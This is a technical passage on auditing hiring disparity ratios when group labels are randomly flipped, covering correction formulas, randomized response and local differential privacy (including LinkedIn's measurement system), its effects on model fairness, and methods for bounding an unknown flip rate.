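With flipped labels, the interval around 0.60 excludes the four-fifths threshold once there are about 3,400 applicants, compared with about 1,100 if the labels are correct. Audits of these sizes have only an even chance of excluding the threshold, because half of all estimates land above 0.60. For an 80% chance, the auditor needs about 7,000 applicants, or 2,300 if the labels are correct. Flipped labels therefore require about three times as many applicants, somewhat more than the factor of 2.56 from the power calculation, which assumed nearly equal positive rates.

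If the auditor wants to describe only these 10,000 applicants, and not the process that selected them, v drops out of the formula. The flips alone still give an interval from 0.52 to 0.69.

In large files, noise that a statistical agency adds to finished totals increases the variance much less than flipping labels does. Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, show that the added noise's contribution to the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If the employer's labels were correct and the agency added noise with a standard deviation of five people to each group's count of acceptances, the variance would rise by 11% with 10,000 applicants and 1% with 100,000. Flipping a tenth of the labels triples the variance at both sizes.

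Nouri and colleagues apply the matrix method to a study of sudden infant death and antibiotics in pregnancy, in which some mothers misreported their antibiotic use. They use the odds ratio, which compares the odds of exposure instead of rates. The correction raises the odds ratio from 1.12 to 1.26 and nearly doubles the variance of its logarithm. The 95% interval, calculated from their figures, widens from 0.83–1.52 to 0.84–1.89. The corrected estimate is further from one, but the evidence for an association is hardly stronger.

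### When too few people remain

The correction becomes unstable when a group's recorded size is barely larger than f times the total number of people. Suppose group 1 makes up 1% of 10,000 applicants, with the same positive rates as before. At f = 0.10, about 1,080 people carry its label, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 80, with a standard error of 31. Subtracting f times all acceptances from the group's recorded acceptances leaves 24, with a standard error of 22, so about 13% of audits would estimate a negative number of acceptances.

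Corrected rates can also exceed one. If such a file had 4,980 acceptances overall, and 530 among 1,030 people with label 1, the corrected rate for group 1 would be (530 − 498)/(1,030 − 1,000) = 1.07. The failure is less obvious when the numerator and denominator are both negative. With 490 acceptances among 980 people with label 1, the formula gives (490 − 498)/(980 − 1,000) = 0.40, a plausible rate for a group with an estimated size below zero. Auditors should therefore check the corrected counts before dividing them.

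A larger file does not always solve the problem. Pinzón, ElSalamouny and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response* that if nobody belongs to a category, its corrected count is negative about half the time at any sample size. The same would happen to the corrected count of acceptances in group 1 if the employer had refused everyone in that group.

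### Keeping estimates possible

Constrained maximum likelihood considers only possible true counts and chooses the ones that make the recorded data most probable. With two groups, the auditor corrects the counts of accepted and refused people separately. If a corrected count is negative, the auditor replaces it with zero and assigns everyone with that outcome to the other group. Group 1's positive rate is then its acceptances divided by the sum of its acceptances and refusals, so it can't fall below zero or exceed one.

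In the file that gave 1.07, the corrected counts for group 1 are 40 acceptances and −2.5 refusals. The constrained method sets the refusals to zero, so the rate becomes exactly one. In the file that gave 0.40, both counts are negative, so the method sets both to zero. Group 1 then has no estimated members and its rate is undefined, which is less misleading than 0.40.

With more than two groups, there are several ways to remove a negative share. Suppose three groups have recorded shares of 4%, 26% and 70%, and f is 0.10. Direct correction gives −1.2%, 24.7% and 76.5%. One method sets the negative share to zero and rescales the others, a second moves to the nearest valid set of shares, and a third uses maximum likelihood. Pinzón and colleagues prove that a simple formula, equivalent to one that Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage gave in 2016, gives the exact maximum-likelihood answer without a slow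 iterative calculation. The formula sets the smallest groups to zero and rescales the other recorded shares before correcting them. For the second group, the three methods give 24.42%, 24.12% and 24.39%, respectively. In experiments by Pinzón and colleagues, either of the first two methods could be the most accurate, depending on how concentrated the population was, and maximum likelihood always ranked between them.

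Any method that rules out impossible values is biased near the limits. If the employer had refused everyone in group 1, raw estimates of the group's acceptances would scatter around zero, and replacing the negative ones with zero would make the average positive. With 200 applicants, the constrained estimate would average about 1.4 acceptances among the group's 20 people, which would make total exclusion look slightly less severe. Auditors who combine results from many small files should therefore add up the raw corrected counts first and apply the limits only to the totals.

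The constraint doesn't provide an interval, and the delta method is unreliable when a corrected count is close to zero. The bootstrap is a common alternative. The auditor resamples the recorded file several thousand times, keeping each person's label and outcome together, calculates the corrected ratio for each new file, and takes the middle 95% of these ratios as the interval. The auditor doesn't flip any labels again, because the recorded file already contains the flips. Osoba and colleagues use bootstrap tests in LinkedIn's system. *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016) proves that a bootstrap works in large samples for a related problem, in which outcomes are misclassified instead of group labels.

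Bootstrap intervals can be asymmetric, which suits a ratio near zero, but they don't solve the problem of tiny groups. If many of the draws give group 1 no members, the file can't support a useful estimate of that group's ratio.

### A wrong flip rate

The correction is only as good as the flip rate the auditor puts into it. Here the true rate is 10% throughout, and only the auditor's assumption changes:

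| Assumed flip rate | Estimated share of group 1 | Corrected rate, group 1 | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 14.4% | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 8% | 11.9% | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 12% | 7.9% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 15% | 4.3% | 0 | 0 |

Assuming too low a flip rate leaves part of the bias in place, while assuming too high a rate exaggerates the disparity. Overestimating the rate causes the larger error. An assumed rate two percentage points too high moves the ratio by 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a rate two points too low. An assumed rate of 15% would wrongly imply that the employer accepted no one in group 1, and any higher rate would give a negative number of acceptances.

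The effect of assuming the wrong flip rate also depends heavily on group size. With two equal groups, assuming a flip rate of 8% or 12% would give ratios of 0.62 or 0.58, both close to the true ratio. If group 1 were 1% of the applicants, assuming 11% would already make its estimated size negative.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, note that it is safe to assume known, independent error probabilities when labels are randomized for privacy, but that in other settings the estimated probabilities can be wrong and the errors correlated. An auditor who has estimated f should include its uncertainty in the ratio's confidence interval. For the employer, a change of one percentage point in f moves the log ratio by about 0.076. Checking 900 randomly chosen labels would give f a standard error of one point, which adds 0.076², or about 0.0057, to the variance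 of the log ratio. The 95% interval for 10,000 applicants then widens from 0.51–0.71 to 0.48–0.75.

Adding applicants to the main file does not reduce the uncertainty in f. With 100,000 applicants, the interval for the corrected ratio would be 0.57 to 0.63 if the auditor knew f exactly, but 0.51 to 0.70 with the estimate from 900 labels. Once the file is large enough, checking more labels narrows this interval more than adding applicants does.

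## Labels randomized on purpose for privacy

When a data holder randomly flips group labels to protect privacy, no one can be certain of a person's group from the recorded label. Stronger privacy requires more flips, which bias the uncorrected disparity ratio more.

### Warner's randomized response

The method began as a way to survey people about sensitive subjects. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner observed that people who do not want to confide in an interviewer may refuse to answer or answer falsely, and argued that letting them randomize their answers could remove the resulting bias. In the original version, according to Utrecht University's *Randomized Response*, each respondent receives two statements, and a game of chance decides which one they call true or untrue. The interviewer hears the answer but does not know which statement it refers to.

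Suppose each of the 10,000 applicants in the running example rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls one to five responds to "I belong to group 1", and anyone who rolls a six responds to "I belong to group 0". If everyone answers honestly, a member of group 1 says "true" with probability 5/6 and a member of group 0 with probability 1/6. Recording "true" as label 1 therefore gives symmetric random flips with f = 1/6. About 2,333 people will say "true", and 1,500 of them belong to group 0. Subtracting the flips, as in the previous section, recovers the group share:

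π = (0.2333 − 0.1667)/(1 − 0.3333) = 0.10

The calculation depends on people following the instructions. If some members of group 1 distrust the die and say "untrue" whatever they roll, the two groups no longer have the same flip rate, and the auditor no longer knows group 1's rate.

### What ε measures

Computer scientists now treat randomized response as a form of local differential privacy. "Local" means that the randomization applies to each person's record before anyone combines the records. The strength of the protection is a number, ε (epsilon). A method satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two true values and any reported value:

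P(report | one true value) ≤ e^ε × P(report | the other true value)

With two groups, the larger probability is 1 − f and the smaller is f. Setting their ratio equal to e^ε gives the flip rate:

f = 1/(1 + e^ε)

A smaller ε means more flips and more privacy. At ε = 0, each label has a 50% chance of being flipped. The 10% flip rate in earlier sections corresponds to an ε of about 2.2, and Warner's method with a die corresponds to about 1.6.

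Bayes' rule shows what an outsider can learn from a label. Seeing label 1 multiplies the odds that a person belongs to group 1 by e^ε. In the running example those odds start at one to nine. At ε = 2 they rise to 7.4 to nine, a probability of 45%. The table gives this probability, the recorded ratio, and the 95% interval for a corrected estimate that lands exactly on 0.60 with 10,000 applicants:

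| ε | Flip rate f | Chance that a person with label 1 is in group 1 | Uncorrected ratio | Interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.1% | 91% | 0.64 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 69% | 0.73 | 0.53 to 0.68 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 45% | 0.82 | 0.50 to 0.72 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 23% | 0.92 | 0.42 to 0.86 |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1.00 | No estimate possible |

The third column equals 1 − α, so the contamination that protects people in group 1 also biases the audit. Without a correction, the employer would pass the four-fifths threshold at any ε below about 2.2. At ε = 2, an auditor who applies a correction can still tell that the true ratio is below 0.8, but usually can't at ε = 1.

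Randomizing the same person's label afresh for every audit weakens the privacy protection, because the values of ε add up for anyone who sees all the results. Two audits at ε = 1 can reveal as much as one at ε = 2, and after many audits the most frequent label is almost certainly the true one. The data holder can avoid this by randomizing each label once and reusing the result, but must then store false labels under real people's names.

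### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn faced this choice when it designed a system for checking its ranking algorithms by race and ethnicity. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early plan to randomize members' self-reported race, encrypt and store the result, and decrypt it for each measurement. LinkedIn rejected the plan partly because it would have left a permanent table with deliberately falsified entries. The final system creates the labels for each measurement and deletes them afterwards.

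The production version, which Osoba and colleagues described in June 2026, combines two sources of race and ethnicity data. About 6% of US members have given their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. For other members, LinkedIn estimates a probability for each of six categories from surname and location, using the geocoding method described earlier. The survey alone would not be enough because it covers few members, and those who answer differ from those who don't.

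Only the survey answers go through randomized response, which keeps the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) when there are K categories. LinkedIn uses ε = 4.5 and six categories, so an answer has a 94.74% chance of staying the same and a 1.05% chance of changing to each of the other five, for a total chance of change of 5.26%. With two categories, the same ε would change only 1.1% of labels. The table for the employer therefore does not apply to LinkedIn, which has more categories and does not use randomized survey answers for most members.

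Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that 4.5 is on the high side for a privacy guarantee used alone. They rely on it mainly to stop anyone from identifying survey respondents by comparing repeated measurements. Within a single measurement, encryption provides most of the protection. One team holds the race probabilities, another holds the outcomes, and neither sees both together with a member's identity. If each measurement draws fresh noise, the formal guarantee weakens with every run, so deleting old labels matters too.

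Before the encrypted calculation, the system takes a small random amount off any probability above 0.825 and spreads it over the other categories. Otherwise a survey answer, which puts all its weight on one category, would stand out from the name-based estimates. The system then calculates a weighted average for each group:

group average = sum of (probability of group × outcome) / sum of (probability of group)

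This formula gives a changed survey answer the same weight as a correct one, so it does not undo the randomization, and Osoba and colleagues describe no other step that does. The randomization therefore mixes the groups and pulls their averages closer together, as in the two-group model.

The effect is probably small for large categories, because only about 0.3% of all members have a changed answer, but it could be larger for a rare category. Suppose a category contains 1% of members, its true ratio to everyone else is 0.60, and LinkedIn knows every non-respondent's category perfectly. About 6% of the people counted in the category would belong elsewhere, and the measured ratio would be about 0.62. In an analysis of the survey answers alone, 52% would belong elsewhere, and the measured ratio would be about 0.81. Errors in the name-based estimates probably distort LinkedIn's results more than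 the randomization does.

LinkedIn knows the probabilities, so it could correct for the random changes, for example by giving each survey answer a weight of 1.056 for the reported category and −0.011 for each of the others. Over the possible random changes, these weights average to exactly one for the true category and zero for the rest. But such unusual weights would reveal which records came from the survey, which LinkedIn's adjustment of high probabilities is meant to prevent.

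Osoba and colleagues measured two ranking systems and found no statistically significant disparity in either. For one, they compared historically marginalized groups with everyone else at the top of a ranking of members, and for the other, they compared the quality of recommendations across all six categories. These results are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they would be with accurate labels, because the method shrinks any real gap. The test was also strict, since they counted a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals did not overlap. For two independent intervals of equal width, that requires a gap about 1.4 times as large as an ordinary significance test does.

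Adding noise to finished results avoids the mixing problem because everyone stays in the right group, although the ratio becomes less precise. Meta does this in its system for measuring the fairness of ad delivery, according to Badrinarayanan and colleagues. The disadvantage is that the calculation requires each person's accurate label.

### A smaller gap without any change in treatment

Several researchers have reported that randomizing group labels makes machine-learning models fairer. A careless test could give this result even if it were false. If the employer makes the same decisions as before but releases labels randomized at ε = 1, the recorded gap in acceptance rates falls from 20 percentage points to 3.9, although no applicant is better off.

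Suppose the employer also trains a screening model on the randomized labels, and this reduces the true gap to 15 points. The recorded gap would be 2.9 points. Someone who compared that with the original 20-point gap would credit the randomization with a reduction of about 17 points, when the true reduction was five.

A fair test has to train the model on randomized labels and then measure the gap with the original ones. Makhlouf and Arcolezi (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, and Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, both did this. Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, also randomized only the training data, 80% of each data set, and tested on the unchanged 20%. The changes in all three studies are therefore changes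 in what the models predict.

### How randomized training labels change a model

A model trained on group labels can learn to treat two people differently even when only their labels differ. Randomizing the labels makes them less useful for prediction, so the model may stop using them. Makhlouf and Arcolezi analyse a simple model that predicts the more common outcome among training records with the same label and the same other characteristics.

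In one of the synthetic data sets, half of the records share the same background. For every 100 records in the whole set, this half contains 35 from the comparison group, all with positive outcomes, and 15 from the disadvantaged group, all with negative outcomes. A model trained on the correct labels accepts the comparison group and rejects the disadvantaged group. After labels are flipped at random with probability f, the records labelled as disadvantaged include 35f positive outcomes and 15(1 − f) negative ones. Once f exceeds 30%, which means ε is below about 0.85, positive outcomes are the majority and a model trained on the flipped labels accepts both groups. At lower flip rates, the predictions do not change.

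The equal treatment reduces accuracy in this example, and the model now makes 15 wrong predictions per 100 records. Makhlouf and Arcolezi found a noticeable loss of accuracy in their synthetic data but a minor one in real data.

They prove that if the other characteristics are unrelated to group membership, training on randomized labels can only leave the gap in positive rates unchanged or move it toward zero. The proof assumes that a group that does worse than the other for one set of characteristics does not do better for any other set. At ε = 0, randomizing the label is equivalent to deleting it, so a developer who has no other use for the labels can get the full effect by leaving them out of the model.

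The guarantee fails when other characteristics are related to group membership, as they usually are. In another synthetic data set, 88% of the disadvantaged group falls into the middle of three background categories, compared with 40% of the comparison group. With correct labels, the model accepts only the comparison group's members in that category, but with enough flips it accepts everyone there. Under the majority rule, the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate rises from 6% to 94%, while the comparison group's stays at 46%. In the experiment, a gap of 0.39 against the disadvantaged group became a gap of 0.46 against the comparison group.

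Unlike symmetric flips in an audit of fixed decisions, training on flipped labels can systematically reverse a disparity, because it changes the decisions themselves.

### Results on real data

Makhlouf and Arcolezi trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on four data sets and averaged 100 runs. On COMPAS, the gap between black and other defendants in predictions of low reoffending risk fell from 0.21 to 0.15. On data about American law students, the gap between black and other students in predicted bar exam passes fell from 0.13 to 0.09. The gap shrank slightly on Adult, a census data set for predicting income. The results on German credit data were unstable, which Makhlouf and Arcolezi attribute to a violation of their assumption, since women do better than men with one kind of credit history and worse with another.

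The gap sometimes shrank without the disadvantaged group doing better. On COMPAS, the rate for black defendants stayed the same while the rate for other defendants fell. On the law school data, the rate for black students rose.

Arcolezi and colleagues randomized four attributes at once and tried seven privacy methods. In the Adult dataset, the attributes were sex, race, native country and age. At ε = 0.25, averaged over 20 runs, the ratio of women's to men's positive prediction rates rose from 0.44 to about 0.48, and the difference between the two rates fell from 0.37 to about 0.34. Accuracy and similar measures fell by about one percentage point.

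The improvement is small for so much noise. If the four attributes share ε equally, ordinary randomized response flips 48% of the sex labels. The training data contain almost no direct information about sex, yet the ratio remains far below four-fifths. Most of the disparity must come from other characteristics in the data or from differences in the outcomes. Because the experiment randomized all four attributes together, it also can't show how much of the improvement came from randomizing sex.

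Arcolezi and colleagues also propose dividing ε in proportion to the number of values each attribute can take, which usually gave better fairness results on Adult. This may be because sex has only two of the 122 values across the four attributes, so it gets less than 2% of the total ε. Even at a total ε of 50, which provides almost no privacy overall, randomized response would flip about 31% of the sex labels.

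Not every measure improved. On data about public health insurance in Texas, predictions were already 17 percentage points more accurate for the group the study treats as disadvantaged, and the difference grew to about 30 points after randomization. The title's claim of no disparate impact is therefore too strong even for the paper's own experiments.

### A mechanism designed to shrink the gap

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, writing in November 2025, asked which way of randomizing a binary label makes the gap in the training data as small as possible at a given ε. They let the two groups have different flip rates. Their Theorem 2 gives the answer:

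larger group: correct label with probability 1/2

smaller group: correct label with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2

Members of the larger group are equally likely to get either label, while most members of the smaller group keep the correct one. In the running example at ε = 2, half of group 0 and 93% of group 1 get label 1. Group 1 makes up 10% of the applicants, but 54% are recorded as group 1, and 83% of those actually belong to group 0.

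For training, they compared this mechanism with ordinary randomized response on the Adult and law school data. They used gradient-boosted trees, another method that combines many decision trees, and averaged 20 runs. With sex as the group, the gaps on the law school data nearly halved at larger values of ε, both for positive predictions overall and for positive predictions among students who had actually passed. On Adult, fairness improved by at least 2%. Accuracy remained similar to that of a model trained on the original labels. (The law school result concerns sex, so it is not comparable with Makhlouf and Arcolezi's reduction in the gap by race.)

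The new mechanism has an advantage at large ε because it discards more information. As ε grows, ordinary randomized response leaves nearly every label correct, and the model returns to its original behaviour. The new mechanism still tosses a coin for everyone in the larger group, no matter how weak the privacy requirement is.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also compared it with methods designed to improve fairness. At ε = 1 on COMPAS, it reduced the gap in positive predictions to 24.3 percentage points, against 26.8 for a method that adjusts a finished model's predictions. Both were 68.1% accurate. On German credit data, it was more accurate than a method that reweights the training records (76.3% against 70.4%), but its average gap in error rates was larger (20.6 points against 17.2). Large disparities remained in both data sets.

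The theory supports these results less firmly than the experiments do. According to Theorem 3, a smaller gap in the training data leads to a smaller gap in the model's predictions. The theorem assumes that the original and randomized data have the same group shares and that the two models are equally accurate. The mechanism breaks the first condition, as the jump from 10% to 54% shows. The proof also measures each model's gap using the labels in its own data set, so the gap for the randomized data does not directly describe how the model treats the true groups.

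Minimizing the recorded gap is the wrong goal for an audit. If the employer's decisions stay the same and ε is 2, ordinary randomized response gives a recorded ratio of 0.82, while Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's mechanism gives 0.94. An auditor who knows both groups' flip rates can still correct the ratio, but detecting a small gap takes about three times as many people under ordinary randomized response as with correct labels, and about 15 times as many under Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's mechanism (see the power calculation in the section on sample size).

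## Estimating or bounding the ratio when the flip rate is unknown

Auditors of ordinary personnel files rarely know the flip rate, and they can't work it out from the recorded labels and outcomes alone. The employer's recorded counts are consistent with a true ratio of 0.80 if every label is right, 0.60 if 10% of the labels are flipped, and zero if 15% are. Without outside information to narrow these possibilities, an auditor can still report the range of true ratios that fit the counts.

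### Three numbers for four unknowns

A file with two labels and two outcomes sorts people into four cells. The employer's file has 720 accepted and 1,080 refused people with label 1, and 4,080 accepted and 4,120 refused people with label 0. The fourth count follows from the total and the other three, so the file supplies only three independent proportions. The flip model has four unknowns: π, r1, r0 and f. Each row of this table describes a different employer, but all four employers would have the same expected file:

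| Flip rate f | True size of group 1 | Accepted, group 1 | Accepted, group 0 | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 720 | 4,080 of 8,200 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 1,444 | 533 | 4,267 of 8,556 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 300 | 4,500 of 9,000 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 429 | 0 | 4,800 of 9,571 | 0 |

Data on more applicants would not reveal the flip rate, because it would only make the estimates of the same four proportions more precise. In statistical terms, the flip rate is not identified, which Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues call the basic difficulty in misclassification problems. According to Evans, Guttman and colleagues, Bross showed in 1954 that a correction needs both error rates. If flips are symmetric, the two rates are equal, but their shared value is still unknown.

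Without the flip model, an auditor can infer less about the disparity. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, consider an auditor with two data sets, one with people's outcomes and the other with their groups. The auditor uses a classifier trained on the second data set to predict the groups in the first. Their Proposition 1 constructs two populations that look identical to this auditor. In one, the system under audit has equal true-positive rates for both groups, and in the other the rates differ by 100 percentage points. The auditor can tell the two populations apart only with records that contain both the outcome and the true group. The flip model avoids this extreme because it assumes that label errors are unrelated to outcomes.

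### What the recorded counts rule out

The corrected number of people in any cell cannot be negative. For accepted members of group 1, the correction gives (720 − f × 4,800)/(1 − 2f), so f can be at most 720/4,800 = 0.15. The other three cells give limits of their own:

| Recorded label | Share of accepted people | Share of refused people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.208 |
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

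The flip rate can't exceed the smallest of these four shares. At f = 0.15, everyone accepted under label 1 would be a mislabeled member of group 0, so the true ratio would be zero.

Between the limits, a higher flip rate always implies a true ratio further from one. Flipping 5.6% of labels and then flipping 5% of the result has the same effect as flipping 10% once. If the true rate is 10%, correcting for 5% therefore leaves the equivalent of a 5.6% flip rate, which still biases the ratio toward one.

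The employer's true ratio therefore lies between 0 and the recorded ratio of 0.804, and every value in that range fits the recorded counts. Under symmetric random flips, a recorded ratio below one is an upper bound on the true ratio, whatever the flip rate is. Allowing for sampling error in a single audit of 10,000 applicants raises the upper limit to about 0.85 at one-sided 95% confidence.

The lower limit on the true ratio is not always zero. Suppose groups 1 and 0 have 5,000 people each and acceptance rates of 0.57 and 0.95, and f is 0.10. The recorded ratio is 0.667. Of the 2,400 refused people, 440 (18.3%) have label 0. This is the smallest of the four shares, so it is also the largest possible flip rate. At that rate group 0 would have no refusals, so r0 would be 1 and r1 would be 0.52. The true ratio must therefore lie between 0.52 and 0.667, and an auditor who doesn't know f can still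 tell that it is below four-fifths. The range is narrow because nearly everyone in the comparison group is accepted.

If everyone in the file has the same flip rate, the limit also applies to each part of the file. Suppose only 12% of the people that one of the employer's departments accepted have label 1. The flip rate is then at most 12% everywhere, and the true ratio for the whole file is at least 0.48. The department has to be large for this bound to be reliable, because a small one can have a low share of label 1 by chance.

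### A known group share

An auditor may know group 1's true share of the applicants from another source, such as a licensing register that covers everyone who applied. Rearranging the formula for the recorded share gives the flip rate:

f = (recorded share − π)/(1 − 2π) = (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.10

This assumes that the outside figure describes these applicants. A census figure for the surrounding region may not, since people don't apply for jobs at random. The result is sensitive to even small mismatches. If the auditor took π to be 8% instead of 10%, the corrected ratio would be 0.49. It would be 0.68 at 12% and 0.15 at 5%.

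The method fails when the groups are nearly equal in size. If they are exactly equal, flips move as many people from group 1 to group 0 as in the other direction, so the recorded share stays at 50% at every flip rate. With π = 0.45 and f = 0.10, the recorded share is 0.46. With 10,000 applicants, that share has a standard error of half a percentage point. Dividing by 1 − 2π, or 0.10, gives a standard error of five points for f, compared with only half a point in the running example.

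The formula's assumptions can be partly checked, because symmetric flips move the recorded share toward 50% but never past it. If the recorded share falls outside the range between π and 50% by more than chance would explain, either the outside figure for π is wrong or the flips are not symmetric.

### Checking a sample of labels

The most direct method is to find out the true group of some people in the file and count the wrong labels. According to Evans and colleagues, Tenenbein proposed this in papers from 1970 to 1972 under the name double sampling. Double sampling uses a cheap, fallible label for everyone and an infallible method for a random part of the file.

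If the auditor checks m random people, the estimated flip rate has a standard error of √[f(1 − f)/m]. The table shows how this affects the 95% interval for a corrected ratio that lands exactly on 0.60, with 10,000 applicants:

| Labels checked | Standard error of f | Interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 0.37 to 0.97 |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 0.45 to 0.79 |
| 900 | 1.0 point | 0.48 to 0.75 |
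| 1,600 | 0.75 points | 0.49 to 0.73 |

About 360 checks are enough for this interval to exclude four-fifths, but an auditor who wants an 80% chance of excluding it needs about 1,600.

Combining the checked labels with the full file is better than using the checked people alone. Among 900 random applicants, only about 90 belong to group 1, and a ratio calculated from the 900 would have an interval from 0.43 to 0.83.

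Checking only people with label 1 is far more efficient than checking people at random. In the running example, half of them are mislabelled, and this share, α, rises by about 5.6 percentage points when f rises by one. Checking 100 people with label 1 therefore measures f about as precisely as checking 1,100 random people, and about 150 such checks could replace the 1,600 random ones. This approach depends on the symmetric model, because the auditor checks nobody with label 0. Awasthi and colleagues also choose whom to check, but their active sampling method makes no assumption about how the group labels go wrong. In experiments on real data, it needed significantly fewer checks than the alternatives.

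Swartz and colleagues point out that double sampling fails when an infallible method doesn't exist or costs too much. There is no laboratory test for race, and a careful interview may only give a more accurate label, which can still be wrong. A random sample also stops being random if some people refuse to answer.

A corrected estimate can depend on whether the benchmark is assumed to be free of error. Kunz, Augustin and Küchenhoff (2010), in *Partially Identified Prevalence Estimation under Misclassification using the Kappa Coefficient*, reanalysed a study of tooth decay among Flemish children that had compared its dentists with one benchmark examiner. Treating the examiner as infallible gave a corrected rate of decay of 30.6% for ten-year-olds. Treating the examiner as fallible, like the other dentists, gave a range of 31.4% to 45.1%, which excludes the first estimate.

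### Recording the label twice

Nobody needs to know the truth if the file has two independent recordings of each label, for instance from an application form and a later survey. Two labels disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The disagreement rate D is therefore 2f(1 − f), and solving for f gives:

f = [1 − √(1 − 2D)]/2

If the two labels disagree for 18% of people, the flip rate is f = (1 − √0.64)/2 = 0.10. The formula does not include the group share, so this method works for groups of any size. Estimating f with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 580 people with two labels, compared with 900 randomly checked labels, because each pair contains two chances to observe a mistake.

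The method underestimates the flip rate when both recordings repeat the same mistake. Suppose each recording is wrong for 10% of people, and 5% of people have the wrong label in both. Then another 5% have only the first label wrong and 5% only the second, so the disagreement rate is 10% instead of the 18% expected if the errors were independent. The formula gives a flip rate of 5.3%, and the corrected ratio is 0.74 instead of 0.60. If a clerk copied the second label from the first, the two would never disagree and the estimated flip rate would be zero, so agreement between records is evidence of accuracy only if they came from separate sources.

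The formula also assumes equal flip rates in both groups. Kunz and colleagues drop this assumption and ask what two recordings can still reveal. They use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

In the running example, the two recordings agree for 82% of people, and chance alone would give 70.5%, so κ is 0.39. With s for the recorded share of group 1, the limits on its true share are:

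lowest π = s/[s + (1 − s)/κ] = 0.079

highest π = s/[s + (1 − s)κ] = 0.36

Group 1's share of the applicants could be anywhere from 8% to 36%, because there are only two equations for three unknowns (that share and the two error rates).

An audit has more to work with, because it also has outcomes. Kunz and colleagues note that two recordings are enough if they cover two populations with the same error rates. If errors are unrelated to outcomes, accepted and refused applicants can serve as the two populations. Let a and b be the probabilities that members of groups 1 and 0 get label 1. Then, among people with either outcome:

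P(both labels are 1) = (a + b) × P(label is 1) − ab

The employer would find two labels of 1 for 288 of the 4,800 accepted people and 612 of the 5,200 refused, which gives:

accepted: 0.060 = 0.150(a + b) − ab

refused: 0.118 = 0.208(a + b) − ab

Subtracting one line from the other gives a + b = 1, and then ab = 0.09, so a is 0.90 and b is 0.10. This recovers both error rates without assuming they are equal. But the estimate is rough, because group 1's share is similar among accepted and refused people. Even if all 10,000 applicants had two labels, the estimated difference between the two flip rates would have a standard error of nearly seven percentage points. The method fails at exact parity because the two equations become identical.

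Three recordings of each person's group can be enough to estimate both the group shares and the error rates. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) uses three models that each predict a person's group. Three binary predictions have eight possible patterns, so their frequencies supply seven independent numbers for each outcome. This matches the number of unknowns, which are the group share and each model's two error rates. Because the calculation treats each outcome separately, the error rates may differ between accepted and refused people. The models don't have to be very accurate, and on the COMPAS data the method worked with models that were only 68.85% accurate.

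However, the equations assume that the three guesses are independent given the true group. Three models that all rely on surnames and addresses will tend to misclassify the same people, and the calculation will then overestimate the models' accuracy.

### Patterns in other features

Lamy and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates from the noisy file itself, with methods that researchers developed for training classifiers on wrong labels. These methods use features beyond the label and the outcome, such as occupation or home town. In any part of the file:

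share with label 1 = f + (1 − 2f) × true share of group 1

If a town has no applicants from group 1, every label of 1 there is a mistake, and the share of applicants with that label equals f. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) generalizes this idea by estimating the lowest and highest probabilities of a recorded label across all combinations of features. The lowest is one group's error rate, and one minus the highest is the other's.

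This requires a feature that perfectly separates the groups, at least for some people. *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017) states a version of this condition for scores, in which every member of one group must score higher than every member of the other. If even the purest town is 5% group 1, then 14% of people there have label 1. An auditor who mistook that 14% for the flip rate would get a corrected ratio of 0.24 instead of 0.60.

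Small samples cause the opposite error. Suppose 20 towns have 100 applicants each, none of them from group 1. At f = 0.10, the town with the lowest share of label 1 will have about 5% on average, by chance. Using 5% as the flip rate would leave the ratio at 0.74. The auditor can avoid this by using one half of the file to choose the town and the other half to measure its share.

Most of the evidence that estimated flip rates are good enough comes from training models. Lamy and colleagues hid the race of some people in data on American law students, so that 20% of one group had the wrong label and nobody in the other did. When they gave their method inaccurate flip rates, the trained model stayed close to one trained on correct labels as long as the assumed rate was reasonably close to the true one. But their method limits the difference between two groups' rates rather than their ratio, and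 a corrected ratio for a small group is more sensitive to errors in the flip rate.

*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) estimates an error rate of 2% for the group labels in deepfake detection data. Nobody can verify the true group of a generated face, so the estimate cannot be checked directly.

### Reporting a range

Economists have developed a general approach to quantities that data cannot pin down, which they call partial identification. The analyst reports every value that fits the data and the stated assumptions. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes a sequence: begin with the data alone, then add assumptions and show how each one changes the range. A single number may come out at the end, but that is not the goal. For the employer, ignoring sampling error, the sequence looks like this:

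| Assumption | Range for the true ratio |
|---|---|
| At most 15% of labels are wrong, in any pattern | 0 to 2.42 |
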